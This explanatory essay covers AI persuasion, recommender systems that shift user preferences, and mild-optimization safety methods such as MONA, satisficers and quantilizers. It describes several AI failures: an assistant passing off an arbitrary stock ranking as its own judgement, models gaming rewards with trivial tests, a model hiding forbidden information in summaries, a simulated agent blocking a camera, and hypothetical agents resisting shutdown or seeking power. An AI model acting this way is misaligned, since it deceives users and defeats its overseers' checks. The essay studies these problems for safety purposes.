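In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) found that an assistant can also change people's decisions without gaining their approval. They asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI system running GPT-5.4, and rank them again. The researchers chose stocks for which several rankings were defensible. They assigned the AI's ranking in advance, rotating through all six possible orders, so its recommendation did not depend on the stocks' merits.

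For half of the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their values and to circumstances such as their job, income and household. The other half got the same evidence about the companies and the same sequence of arguments, without this tailoring. With tailoring, 59.2 percent of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent without it. Tailoring also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking. Adapting the AI's tone to the participant's personality had no reliable effect.

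Participants who received tailored arguments reported feeling more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable. Tailoring also had no detectable effect on how likely they said they were to invest or on their confidence in their ranking, so its effect may be limited to choices between similar options.

This seems to be at least partly manipulation, because at least some of the extra movement probably came from persuasion that did not inform. The AI presented an arbitrary ranking as its own judgement, and mentioning a person's job adds no information about a drug company. However, the AI used only the company facts on display, and relating a choice to someone's values can help them think.

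Rahman and colleagues wrote the tailoring into the AI's instructions, so the experiment does not show that training would produce it. Tailoring did not improve the AI's ratings, so training on ratings would have done little to encourage it. Training would be more likely to encourage tailoring if it were based on what people decide, such as whether they accept a recommendation or buy a product.

### Changing what users want

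Suppose a feed shows one video today and one tomorrow. The viewer would watch a cooking video for six minutes on either day. They would watch a clip of strangers arguing for only four minutes today, but seeing it would give them a taste for such clips, and they would watch another for ten minutes tomorrow.

A feed that counts only today's minutes shows cooking, because six beats four, and does the same tomorrow, for a total of 12. A feed that counts both days shows the arguments, because 4 + 10 = 14. It gives up two minutes today to create a viewer who is worth more tomorrow. If each of tomorrow's minutes counts for a fraction γ of one of today's, the arguments win when

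4 + 10γ > 6 + 6γ,

which means when γ is above one half. The total says nothing about whether the viewer wanted to become someone who watches strangers argue.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated this incentive over longer sequences. It represented each user's preference as a direction on a circle, and nearly all users began around 130 degrees. Users chose more predictably near two other directions, so a feed could get more engagement there. Users also drifted towards preferences they expected the feed to satisfy. A recommender trained on long-term engagement moved users far from where they had started and gathered them in one region. A short-sighted recommender had a weaker version of the same effect.

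Real designers can't observe preferences, so Carroll and colleagues tested whether a model could estimate them from behaviour. They trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories to predict each user's next choice. The network estimated the user's current preferences, and an assumed rule converted these into likely choices. Its estimates were nearly as accurate as those of a method that knew exactly how preferences changed. Designers could use a model like this to test a new recommender on simulated users before releasing it.

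Designers also need a way to tell which changes in users' preferences are unwelcome. Carroll and colleagues penalize departures from "safe shifts" that they somewhat trust, rather than trying to define good changes. Their two references are the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with a random feed, which they call natural shifts. Training scores each chosen item by the user's current preferences and by each reference, then maximizes the sum of the three scores.

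This changes the outcome in the two-day example. With the viewer's initial preferences as the only reference, the cooking videos score 12 for minutes watched and 12 by those preferences, for a total of 24. The arguments score 14 for minutes watched but only 8 by those preferences, for a total of 22. The feed now scores higher by showing cooking, even though it still looks ahead.

In the simulations, with full knowledge of how users behave, the recommenders scored as follows:

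| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30 percent, but the recommender now served items that users would also have liked with their original or natural preferences. Training on the learned user model gave similar results. However, that model overestimated the unpenalized long-horizon recommender's score by random-feed preferences, at 2.05 when the true figure was −1.09. The penalized recommender still scored higher under the model, but a designer relying on it would have underestimated the harm.

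Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that long-horizon training could earn more reward by changing users, and real preferences may behave differently. The baselines for judging those changes are also debatable. Using people's initial preferences as the baseline penalizes a feed for introducing someone to jazz, and the random feed used as a baseline also influences its users. They accept that their penalty will sometimes discourage harmless changes.

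### Does a short horizon protect users?

The simplest response to the two-day example is to stop the feed from counting tomorrow's viewing time. Carroll and colleagues object that short-sighted systems change preferences too, as their simulation illustrates. If the viewer had watched the arguments for seven minutes today instead of four, a feed that counted only today would have shown them, and the viewer's tastes would have changed anyway. A short horizon removes the reward for changing the viewer's tastes, but the feed can still change them by accident.

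Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, nevertheless make a case for short horizons. Their concern is with AI agents that learn plans too obscure for people to recognize as harmful. The method, developed at Google DeepMind, is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses actions to maximize

reward now + rewards expected later,

while MONA replaces the second term:

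reward now + an overseer's approval now.

The overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be later, without seeing what it leads to. The agent can therefore still learn long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

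They compared ordinary training with MONA in three settings. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivial tests, which its own poor code could pass. MONA earned less measured reward but produced programs that did better on independent tests. In another setting, a model had to summarize applications, leaving out a piece of information it was not allowed to use, and then decide from the summary. It learned to hide that information in the wording with ordinary training, but not with MONA.

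In the third setting, the researchers varied the horizon. A simple simulated agent had to push one box into a hole, at which point a camera would end the task. The agent could instead block the camera with one of two boxes, then push both into the hole and collect the reward twice. It became more likely to use this trick as the horizon grew. When the overseer's approval was unreliable, an agent with a very short horizon often failed to do the task at all, but some intermediate horizon still gave good performance without the trick.

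The protection works only if approval doesn't depend on outcomes. In a variant of the applications experiment, approval was based on how the task turned out when a fixed copy of the model finished it, and the hidden information reappeared. A feed that approved items based on whether similar viewers came back the next month would have the same flaw, because it would again reward whatever brings people back.

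Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not prevent single-step manipulation, such as sycophancy. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the therapy and political conversations involved a single reply, so a shorter horizon could not have helped. It might have helped in the advice setting, where the model was rewarded in a later turn for encouraging someone to try something risky. MONA may also reduce performance, because it rules out excellent plans that the overseer can't understand. In early 2025, its developers thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time.

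Whether a feed should use a short horizon or a penalty on preference shifts depends on how much its designers trust their model of the user. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the penalized long-horizon recommender stayed much closer to users' original preferences than the short-sighted one did. But the penalty is itself a proxy. It also requires a learned user model, which a short horizon does not, and a recommender trained against such a model can exploit its errors.

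However, a short horizon also has a drawback in the two-selves model. A feed optimized only for the current visit gains nothing by limiting how much it tempts system 1, even when the user is about to quit for good. Counting future visits does limit the temptation, but only at a high level. Such a feed does best with p just under 0.83, where the user in the earlier example stays for nearly 15 items and gets almost nothing out of them.

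## Does an agent that aims for "good enough" stay modest?

A system with a short horizon counts fewer rewards but still tries to maximize their total. A satisficing system accepts a total that is good enough. Whether this keeps it modest depends on how it chooses among acceptable options and what it does to meet its standard.

### Simon's satisficing

The idea began as a description of people. Economists commonly assumed that a rational person knows all the options, can work out the consequences of each and picks the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Herbert Simon (1955) argued that real people lack the knowledge and ability to compute this, so they simplify the problem until they can handle it. Simon first used the term "bounded rationality" for this approach in 1957, according to Competition Policy International, which reprinted the paper.

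An agent can simplify a decision by sorting outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, without ranking them further. A chess player who finds a forced win doesn't need to ask whether another would be more elegant. Simon called the boundary between the two classes the aspiration level. A satisficer looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches this level. The level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

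In a second paper, from 1956, Simon imagined an animal that needs only food, which lies in heaps scattered at random. Suppose one place in a hundred has food, the animal sees ten new places with every move, and it can go 50 moves without eating. It starves only if 500 places in a row are empty, which has a probability of about 0.7 percent. When food is this easy to find, planning the best route would gain the animal very little.

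Selling a house shows what an aspiration level does when search is costly. Suppose offers arrive one at a time, each equally likely to fall anywhere between $200,000 and $300,000, and waiting for each one costs $2,000. If the seller takes the first offer of at least a thousand dollars times a, then in thousands of dollars

average proceeds = (a + 300)/2 − 2 · 100/(300 − a).

The first term is the average sale price, and the second is the cost of waiting.

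| Aspiration level | Average number of offers | Average sale price | Average proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 1 | $250,000 | $248,000 |
| $250,000 | 2 | $275,000 | $271,000 |
| $280,000 | 5 | $290,000 | $280,000 |
| $290,000 | 10 | $295,000 | $275,000 |
| $298,000 | 50 | $299,000 | $199,000 |

The best level is $280,000. A seller who holds out for nearly the highest possible price does worse than one who takes the first offer. Someone who doesn't know the range of offers can't calculate the best level, but could start high and lower it after every few refusals.

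Here satisficing is just a good way to maximize proceeds when searching costs money. If each offer cost $20 instead of $2,000, the best aspiration level would rise to $298,000. An AI system that satisficed only to save effort would likewise become more demanding as computing got cheaper. To stay modest, it would have to stop at "good enough" even when doing better would take no extra effort.

### Is it rational to settle for less?

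Philosophers disagree about whether stopping at "good enough" can be rational. Michael Slote defends it in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989). He describes someone at work in mid-afternoon, neither hungry nor full, with a refrigerator of free snacks beside the desk. They would enjoy a snack but turn it down because they are fine as they are. Slote considers this moderate and not irrational.

Philip Pettit had already objected to an earlier version of Slote's view in 1984. If someone ranks one option above another and can have either, the ranking gives them a reason to take the first, so they need some other reason to justify taking the second. Without one, refusing the snack looks arbitrary. If their reason is that they value not always wanting more, then refusing is the better choice overall, and they haven't settled for less. Simon anticipated a similar complaint about a house seller who would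 be very satisfied with either $16,000 or $25,000 but would surely take the higher price if offered both.

Studies of people complicate the matter, because someone can get more of what is easy to count and be less happy with it. *Maximizing Versus Satisficing* (Schwartz et al., 2002) used a 13-item questionnaire to measure how strongly people seek the best option. Higher scorers tended to be less happy, less optimistic and less satisfied with life, and reported more depression and regret.

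*Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, 2006) followed 548 students looking for their first jobs after graduation. Maximizers found jobs with average starting salaries of $44,515, 20 percent more than the $37,085 satisficers got. But they were less satisfied with those jobs and felt more anxious and overwhelmed during the search. According to The Psychologist, the researchers' explanation is that pursuing the best leads people to consider very many possibilities, which raises their expectations and gives them more to regret. Maximizers were also more likely to fantasize about jobs they hadn't applied for.

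The students were not randomly assigned to maximize or satisfice, so an anxious temperament might explain both the longer search and the unhappiness. Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008), in *Are Maximizers Really Unhappy?*, found little link between maximizing and unhappiness when they used a questionnaire that measured only the desire for the best option. Regret and disappointment are also human reactions, so these studies don't show that a recommender would serve people better by satisficing.

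Pettit's objection may matter more for the systems designers build than for the designers themselves. Designers who give up some watch time aren't knowingly accepting less of what they value, because watch time is only a proxy for it. But if a system ranks its plans only by watch time, the limit rules out the plans it ranks highest, and a capable system might find ways around the limit.

### Why a threshold alone permits extremes

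A feed that accepts any video with an estimated watch time above twenty seconds rules out only dull ones. It would accept a pleasant video that lasts half a minute, but also one that holds people for ten minutes by playing on their fears. What viewers see depends on how the feed chooses among the accepted videos, and a feed that always picked the most gripping one would still comply with the rule.

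Choosing at random among acceptable videos makes any single extreme video unlikely, but as the threshold rises, extreme videos make up a larger share of the acceptable ones. A satisficer with a high threshold can therefore fail in the same way as a system that optimizes hard, as Majka and El-Mhamdi's threshold model implies.

Uncertainty creates another problem. Suppose designers want an agent to make at least nine paperclips. Since it can never be quite sure how many it has made, they could give it any of these rules:

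- Accept any action that makes the expected number at least nine.
- Maximize the probability of having at least nine.
- Maximize the expected number, but count any paperclips beyond nine as worth nothing.

Under the first rule, the agent may accept a one-in-a-million chance of making ten million paperclips, because the expected number is ten. Under the other two rules, it chooses a safe nine instead, but there is no limit on the effort it can put into securing them. Once it is 99 percent sure that it has nine, it can count them again to become 99.9 percent sure. It can then make spares, guard the store and prevent anyone from switching it off, because each step adds a little more certainty.

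### Could a satisficer turn itself into a maximizer?

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an agent that follows the first rule. Such an agent is content once it is 90 percent sure of having made ten paperclips, so it doesn't have to keep counting. Armstrong argues that it may still be as dangerous as a maximizer if it can rewrite itself. With U for the score and E for its expected value,

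E(U, if an agent maximizing U exists) ≥ E(U, if an agent satisficing U exists).

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected score, so replacing a satisficer with a maximizer can't lower the expected score unless others punish maximizers specifically. Suppose a satisficer has found a complicated plan that meets its standard. It could also meet the standard by rewriting itself as a maximizer and letting that agent carry out the plan, which may be easier if the rewrite is simpler than the plan.

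The argument shows only that a satisficer may accept becoming a maximizer, not that it would want to. One reader objected that a satisficer already above its threshold would be content to stay as it was. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would meet the threshold, while remaining a satisficer might not.

Another reader described a case in which only the rewrite works. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses, ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine because they meet her target, so her expected prize is

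½ · 8 + ½ · 9 = 8.5.

As a maximizer she would hold out for the ten, which gives

½ · 8 + ½ · 10 = 9.

Only the second figure reaches her target, so she rewrites herself before the toss. She could avoid this by choosing a complete plan in advance and keeping to it, but in this game she would still act like a maximizer. In other games, several plans might reach her target, and she could choose a modest one.

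Armstrong's argument applies only to agents that can change how they make decisions or create other agents. A ranking model that only scores videos can't do either. A satisficer that writes and runs programs may be able to. Even without altering itself, it could build a maximizing helper to gather what it needs, and the helper might keep gathering after the satisficer had enough.

Whether the agent has reason to become a maximizer also depends on the form of its goal. If it must keep the expected number of paperclips between 8 and 11, a maximizer would overshoot, so the agent has good reason not to become one. Armstrong kept working on the definition of a satisficer in several 2015 posts listed on GreaterWrong's *Satisficer* page, including *Defining a limited satisficer* and *Creating a satisficer*.

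### More ways to survive than to die

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raise a related concern that doesn't depend on self-modification. They ask how an agent would behave under many possible goals. In their simplified version of Pac-Man, going left means immediate death, while going right leads to either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the most valuable outcome in two of the six possible orders, so a maximizer dies under those two and survives under the other four.

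A decision rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if a fixed rearrangement of the values turns every goal that favours A into one that favours B. If n such rearrangements exist and always produce different goals, then among the goals made by reordering the same values, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. Turner and Tadepalli treat survival as a simple form of power, because a living agent has more options than a dead one.

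This tendency also provably holds for agents that don't maximize, including satisficers that choose at random among acceptable outcomes. If the satisficer in the Pac-Man example accepts anything worth at least 3, it certainly survives under the two orders in which death is worth 0. Under the other four, death and one fruit are both acceptable, so it is as likely to survive as to die.

Averaged over the six orders, the maximizer and the satisficer each survive two-thirds of the time. An agent that ignores its goal and picks one of the three outcomes at random survives just as often, and Turner and Tadepalli count that agent as retargetable too. All three tend to survive because two outcomes require survival and only one requires death. The result shows that satisficing doesn't remove a bias towards keeping options open, but it doesn't show that a satisficer would overcome resistance in order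 to survive.

The theorem also counts every reordering of a goal's values equally, although designers choose goals for a purpose. The theorem is most worrying when the goal concerns final outcomes, and Turner and Tadepalli are less concerned about agents that can be retargeted only over their immediate actions. Their proof for quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, assumes that every option in that distribution is equally likely. This would usually be false for a base distribution drawn from ordinary human behaviour.

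Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to make agents more retargetable. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an older learning method called DQN never leaves the first room, whatever rewards it receives for collecting items. A method that explores better can reach items in other rooms, so changing the rewards for those items can change where it goes. A weak system may therefore seem modest only because it can't carry out an ambitious plan.

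A feed that plans over many visits has more possible futures if a viewer keeps the app than if they delete it. The theorem requires a symmetry among these futures that is hard to establish in a real feed. Without it, the theorem does not support the inference that most goals for such a feed would favour keeping the viewer.

### Aiming for a range

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, design agents whose goals can have upper limits. Designers choose one or more measurements and specify which expected totals are acceptable. For example, an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit for no more than a euro each becomes

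oranges + apples = 10 and cost ≤ 10.

Within those limits, nothing in the instruction makes a lower bill better, and buying an eleventh apple would break it. With a single measurement, the agent works as follows:

1. Working back from the end of the task, it calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach from each situation and after each action.
2. It picks a candidate action by any method its designers choose, including at random.
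3. It shifts the target range just far enough to fit within what the candidate can achieve, and shrinks the range if necessary.
4. If the shifted range is too high, it picks another action that leads to a lower total. If the range is too low, it picks one that leads to a higher total.
5. It sets the odds of the two actions so that their average stays within the original target, giving the candidate as much probability as possible.
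6. It draws one of the actions at random, carries it out, adjusts the target to the new situation and repeats the process.

Suppose the target is 9 to 11 paperclips and the candidate action is to start a large machine, which would lead to an expected total between 14 and 30. Working by hand would lead to between 0 and 8. The agent shifts the target up to 14–16 for the machine and down to 6–8 for handwork. It then starts the machine with probability 3/8, because

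3/8 · (14 to 16) + 5/8 · (6 to 8) = 9 to 11.

Dima and colleagues prove that the expected total falls within the target whenever the target is achievable and the agent has suitable reference plans. With one measurement, these are the plans with the lowest and highest totals. With d measurements, the agent uses d + 1 plans whose expected results surround a point in the target.

The guarantee applies only to the average. In the paperclip example, the agent aims for about 15 if it starts the machine and about 7 if it doesn't, so a typical run misses the target either way. Designers can reduce this problem by making the agent favour actions whose results vary less.

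Because the agent is free to choose among adequate actions in step 2, it can also apply other safety criteria there. It might favour actions close to ordinary human behaviour, or avoid situations where a malfunction could cause widespread disorder. Dima and colleagues advise against maximizing any of these criteria, since that could reintroduce the original problem. They suggest that choosing at random among adequate actions is itself a useful safeguard, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

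An upper limit answers part of Armstrong's argument, because the agent no longer gains by becoming a maximizer of the same score. But the design needs a model of how actions change the world, and the proofs cover only finite tasks in which no situation recurs. In their main experiments, Dima and colleagues measured how much computation the method needs, not whether it makes agents safer. With only one measurement, the agent also has to work out the maximizing plan in step 1, even though it doesn't follow that plan.

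A modest target can still conflict with what people want. A feed that aims for 25 to 35 minutes of viewing per person per day could try to draw back someone who wants to stop after five, because stopping would make it miss the target. If the target covers only the average across users, the feed can meet it with nine people who watch for 20 minutes and one who watches for two hours. Turning off the paperclip agent too early also prevents it from reaching its target, however small. Modest targets do leave more room for compromise, and one reader of Armstrong's post suggested that a satisficer might avoid trying to take over the world because the attempt would provoke opposition.

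### Thresholds for a language model's answers

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) brings satisficing to language models with a method called SITAlign, which guides a model as it writes and requires no further training. It maximizes one criterion and requires the others only to reach set minimums. For example:

maximize expected helpfulness − β · KL divergence from the original model

subject to expected harmlessness ≥ threshold.

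At each step, SITAlign considers ten possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). It has a language model complete the answer from each one and estimates how the completed answers would score on every criterion. It then favours tokens with better expected scores, giving harmlessness only about as much extra weight as the answer needs to reach the threshold.

The case for a threshold comes from a test of a harmlessness reward model whose scores ranged from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90 percent of the answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless, so pushing for higher scores seemed to offer little benefit. GPT-4 then compared different methods' answers to a set of safety-related prompts with the original model's answers. SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3 percent better than that of a leading method that maximizes a weighted mixture of criteria. The mixture method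 did better on harmlessness, where SITAlign aimed only for a 50 percent rate of wins and ties.

SITAlign satisfices on the safeguard but still maximizes the main goal. It could therefore exploit errors in the helpfulness score, restrained only by the KL penalty and the thresholds. When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, it can also reduce harmlessness to the required minimum. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves the question of whether satisficing reduces overoptimization to future research.

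### Treating near-equal answers as ties

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, tested a different kind of limit and did measure its effect on proxy exploitation. They noted that reward models often give very different scores to equally good answers. For example, a request to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019 can be answered correctly with Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, or Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. One widely used reward model scored Djokovic at −1.3 and Farah at −19.3, slightly below the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, who didn't win that year.

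Even a reward model that always ranks better answers above worse ones can have this problem. Suppose each real step in quality adds s points, and irrelevant features such as style add or subtract up to s/2. A better answer then always scores higher than a worse one, but two equally good answers almost never score the same. Training rewards the difference, so the model learns the irrelevant features too. One remedy is to treat any two scores less than ε steps apart as a tie. If the irrelevant part is evenly spread over its range, then for answers one step apart in quality,

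chance of correctly separating them = 1 − ε²/2,

and for equally good answers,

chance of correctly treating them as tied = ε(2 − ε).

The average of these two chances is at most 5/6 for any value of ε. But if answers are simply good or bad, a cutoff midway between the two groups' average scores gets every case right.

Real reward models don't indicate where such cutoffs should be, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them by scoring each answer four times, switching off a random 2 percent of the reward model's internal signals each time. The variation among the scores shows how uncertain the reward model is. They group answers whose scores are probably close enough and use each group's rank as the reward for every answer in it. This lengthened training by about 15 percent.

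One experiment used deliberately flawed reward models to test whether the method reduces exploitation. Most of the training comparisons favoured answers that followed instructions correctly, but 10 or 20 percent favoured hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". A language model trained on the raw scores from the 20 percent version filled its answers with hedges and got worse at following instructions. A model trained on grouped scores hedged less and kept its ability to follow instructions. On one riddle, its answer was the same at step 112 of training as at step 64, while the model trained on raw scores had become steadily more evasive.

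They then used four existing reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two strengths of KL penalty, and tested it on instructions and two kinds of mathematics problem. Grouping improved the results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of these 24 comparisons. In the other 14, the difference was within one standard deviation.

The last finding offers limited reassurance because each comparison used only three training runs. In one case, the average mathematics score fell from 51.6 with raw rewards to 33.4 with grouped ones. This counted as no clear difference because one of the three runs collapsed, which made the results vary widely. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the collapse to a failure that also occurs with raw rewards, in which the model answers the worked examples in its prompt instead of the question. All the training used the same language model and learning method.

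Grouping answers by score makes the system indifferent to small differences, much as Simon's chooser is indifferent among satisfactory options, but training still favours the highest group. Grouping also limits the effect of extreme scores, since an answer with a wildly inflated score ranks only one step above the next group. It can't correct large mistakes in the reward model. If the model scores flattery well above honest criticism, the two will fall into different groups, and training will still favour flattery.

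## What does a quantilizer guarantee?

A satisficer that chooses at random among acceptable options is as likely to pick a bizarre one as a familiar one. A quantilizer also chooses at random among good options, but favours those common in ordinary behaviour. Designers can therefore cap the harm it does, relative to ordinary behaviour, without knowing what form the harm will take.

### The rule and its bound

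Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. Designers first choose a base distribution, a list of ordinary actions with their probabilities. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them. A q-quantilizer ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q and draws one at random. The fraction is measured by probability, so the top tenth may contain thousands of rare actions or part of a single common one.

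If D(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution, the quantilizer takes it with probability

Q(a) = D(a)/q if a ranks above the cutoff,

Q(a) = 0 if a ranks below it,

and the action at the cutoff gets whatever probability is left. With q = 1, the quantilizer simply copies the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer that is restricted to actions with some chance of occurring in the base distribution.

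Suppose a feed chooses among four kinds of video, and the kind with the longest predicted watch time holds people by playing on their fears:

| Kind of video | Predicted watch time | Ordinary feed | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative clip | 600 seconds | 0.2% | 2% | 20% | 100% |
| Long story | 90 seconds | 3.8% | 38% | 80% | 0% |
| Comedy sketch | 45 seconds | 16% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
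| Everyday clip | 15 seconds | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 0.1-quantilizer raises average predicted watch time from about 24 seconds to 73 and shows manipulative clips ten times as often as the ordinary feed does. The 0.01-quantilizer raises watch time to 192 seconds and shows manipulative clips a hundred times as often as the ordinary feed.

Those factors are the most that any feed built this way can reach. Every action gets D(a)/q, something less, or nothing, so

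Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be zero but never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected harm of the base distribution.

The designers don't need to know c. The same inequality covers manipulation, misinformation and harms that nobody has thought of yet, provided each is rare in the base distribution.

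The table shows the worst case, in which the manipulative clips are all at the top of the ranking. If they were spread evenly through it, the quantilizer would show them 0.2 percent of the time, as the ordinary feed does. A feed that ranks by watch time is probably closer to the worst case, because the techniques that make a clip manipulative also make it hard to stop watching. The bound also becomes useless when q is too small. At q = 0.002, a quantilizer could show only manipulative clips.

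### Why no other chooser does better

Other rules could also keep expected harm within 1/q times the base level, but Taylor proved that none can achieve a higher average proxy score than a quantilizer if the limit has to hold for every possible kind of harm.

If all the harm comes from a single action a, the expected harm of a rule is proportional to P(a), the probability that the rule takes that action. The base distribution's expected harm is likewise proportional to D(a), so a rule that meets this requirement must have P(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Any action might be the harmful one, so this cap applies to all of them. A quantilizer gets the highest average score possible under these caps by giving the best-scoring action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out.

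The proof assumes that designers know nothing about where the harm lies. If they have reason to think the proxy is least reliable at the extreme top, they may do better by excluding the highest scores as well as the low ones. In the table, excluding every prediction above five minutes would remove all the manipulative clips, but also any excellent film that people watched for as long.

### From one recommendation to a hundred

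A feed makes many choices, and the bound applies separately to each. Suppose it fills 100 places, drawing independently for each, with manipulative clips at the top of the ranking every time:

| | Ordinary feed | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of manipulative clips | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| Chance of at least one | 18% | 87% | Nearly 100% |
| Chance that three particular places all hold one | 1 in 125 million | 1 in 125,000 | 1 in 125 |

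The average number grows by the same factor as before. If each clip does separate harm, such as wasting ten minutes, total harm also stays within 1/q times the base level, however many places there are. But if the harm requires a particular sequence of clips, the factors multiply, so a sequence of n choices can become up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely. With q = 0.1, a particular sequence of three clips can become up to 1,000 times as likely.

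Taylor illustrates the problem with two identical games in which the player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The base distribution is uniform, and q is one-eighth. A quantilizer applied to each game separately names a number between 0.875 and 1 both times. If it instead chooses both numbers together, it draws from the best eighth of all pairs, which are those that add up to at least 1.5. Suppose harm occurs only when both numbers are at least 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair once in 64 tries. Separate quantilizers produce one every time, which is 64 times the base level of harm, while the quantilizer that chooses pairs produces one once in eight tries, or eight times the base level.

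Quantilizing whole sequences restores the bound but gives up much of the benefit. In the two-game example, the average total is 1.88 when the games are quantilized separately, 1.67 when they are quantilized together, and 1 under the base distribution. The gap widens as sequences get longer. Over 100 such games with q = 0.1, separate quantilizers would average 95 points, one quantilizer choosing the whole series would average about 55, and the base distribution would average 50. Good luck in some games cancels bad luck in others, so even the best tenth of ordinary series are only slightly better than average.

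Taylor describes a case in which it would be disastrous to assume that harms simply add up. Every minute, a trading system buys or sells one share, and the base distribution is a fair coin toss. Another computer records each choice as a 1 or a 0 and, after a million choices, runs the resulting file as a program. No choice ever becomes more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, yet the system's choices could form a dangerous program that coin tosses would practically never produce.

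Harm to autonomy often builds up over a sequence of actions. One video that makes strangers' quarrels look exciting probably changes nobody, but a hundred might create a taste for them, as happened to the simulated users in Carroll and colleagues' experiments. A quantilizer that draws each video separately guarantees little about the effect of years of watching, but treating those years as a single choice would leave it almost unable to optimize.

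If a platform retrains using its own recent logs as the base distribution, each round of quantilizing starts from the results of the last. With q = 0.1, the share of manipulative clips could rise from 0.2 percent to 2 percent in the first round, 20 percent in the second, and 100 percent in the third. The bound would hold in every round, but only relative to a base that contained more manipulative clips each time. To prevent this, the platform would have to fix the base distribution in advance or collect it from people who aren't using the quantilized feed.

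### Quantilizing a long plan

Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the field, found a middle course between separate choices and whole sequences. Kosoy's version, quantilal control, measures how often a system brings about each situation, not how often it takes each action. It requires a reference policy, meaning a trusted rule for acting, which plays the part of the base distribution. Let Z(s) be the share of time that the system spends in situation s, with later times counting for less, and let Z₀(s) be the same share under the reference policy. The system then maximizes

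average reward − η · the largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s),

where η reflects how much unseen harm the reference policy might do. If the reference policy keeps a viewer in a late-night binge 1 percent of the time and the new policy does so 5 percent of the time, the ratio for that situation is 5. The formula uses the largest ratio because, in the worst case, all the unseen harm is concentrated in the situation whose share has grown most.

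Kosoy proved that the best policy of this kind needs no memory of the past. If the weight on later times falls by a constant factor at each step, the same rule works at every moment, though it generally has to include some randomness. A computer can find the policy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so quantilizing a plan is not fundamentally harder than maximizing one. The calculation requires a complete model of how actions lead from one situation to another.

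The guarantee still assumes that harm adds up over situations, so how well it protects a viewer depends on what counts as a situation. If a situation includes only which video is playing, the guarantee will miss a gradual change of taste. If it includes the viewer's current tastes, the guarantee can limit how often the feed produces tastes that are rare under the reference policy. Including the viewer's entire history could cover any sequence, but the system would then be choosing whole sequences again, which reduces how much it can optimize.

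### What should count as ordinary?

A video feed that picks ten videos at random from the top fifty of 500 candidates is roughly a 0.1-quantilizer. Its base distribution is the pool of 500 candidates left by an initial filter. That filter often selects for predicted engagement, so even the "ordinary" videos in the pool have already been optimized once.

Past logs have the same weakness. They are plentiful and show what people watched, but they come from feeds that were tuned to hold attention. If 5 percent of the logged videos were manipulative, a 0.1-quantilizer might show such videos half the time. The quantilized feed inherits any manipulation in the base distribution, and it amplifies manipulative videos more when they score higher on the proxy.

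A user's searches are closer to what they set out to find, but they are scarce and don't always reflect what the person would endorse. Someone trying to give up gambling may still look up the odds. Subscriptions usually reflect a more deliberate choice, though an old one may no longer suit the user, and a channel can change after people subscribe. Both sources also restrict discovery. A quantilizer never selects anything with zero probability in its base distribution, so it would never recommend jazz to someone who had never searched for it or subscribed to a jazz channel.

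Designers could mix these sources, making the base level of harm a weighted average of the two. If 90 percent of the base distribution came from subscriptions, where 0.1 percent of videos were manipulative, and 10 percent came from the wider catalogue, where 1.1 percent were, the overall rate would be 0.2 percent. The mixture leaves room for discovery, but the catalogue would supply over half of the manipulative videos despite its small share.

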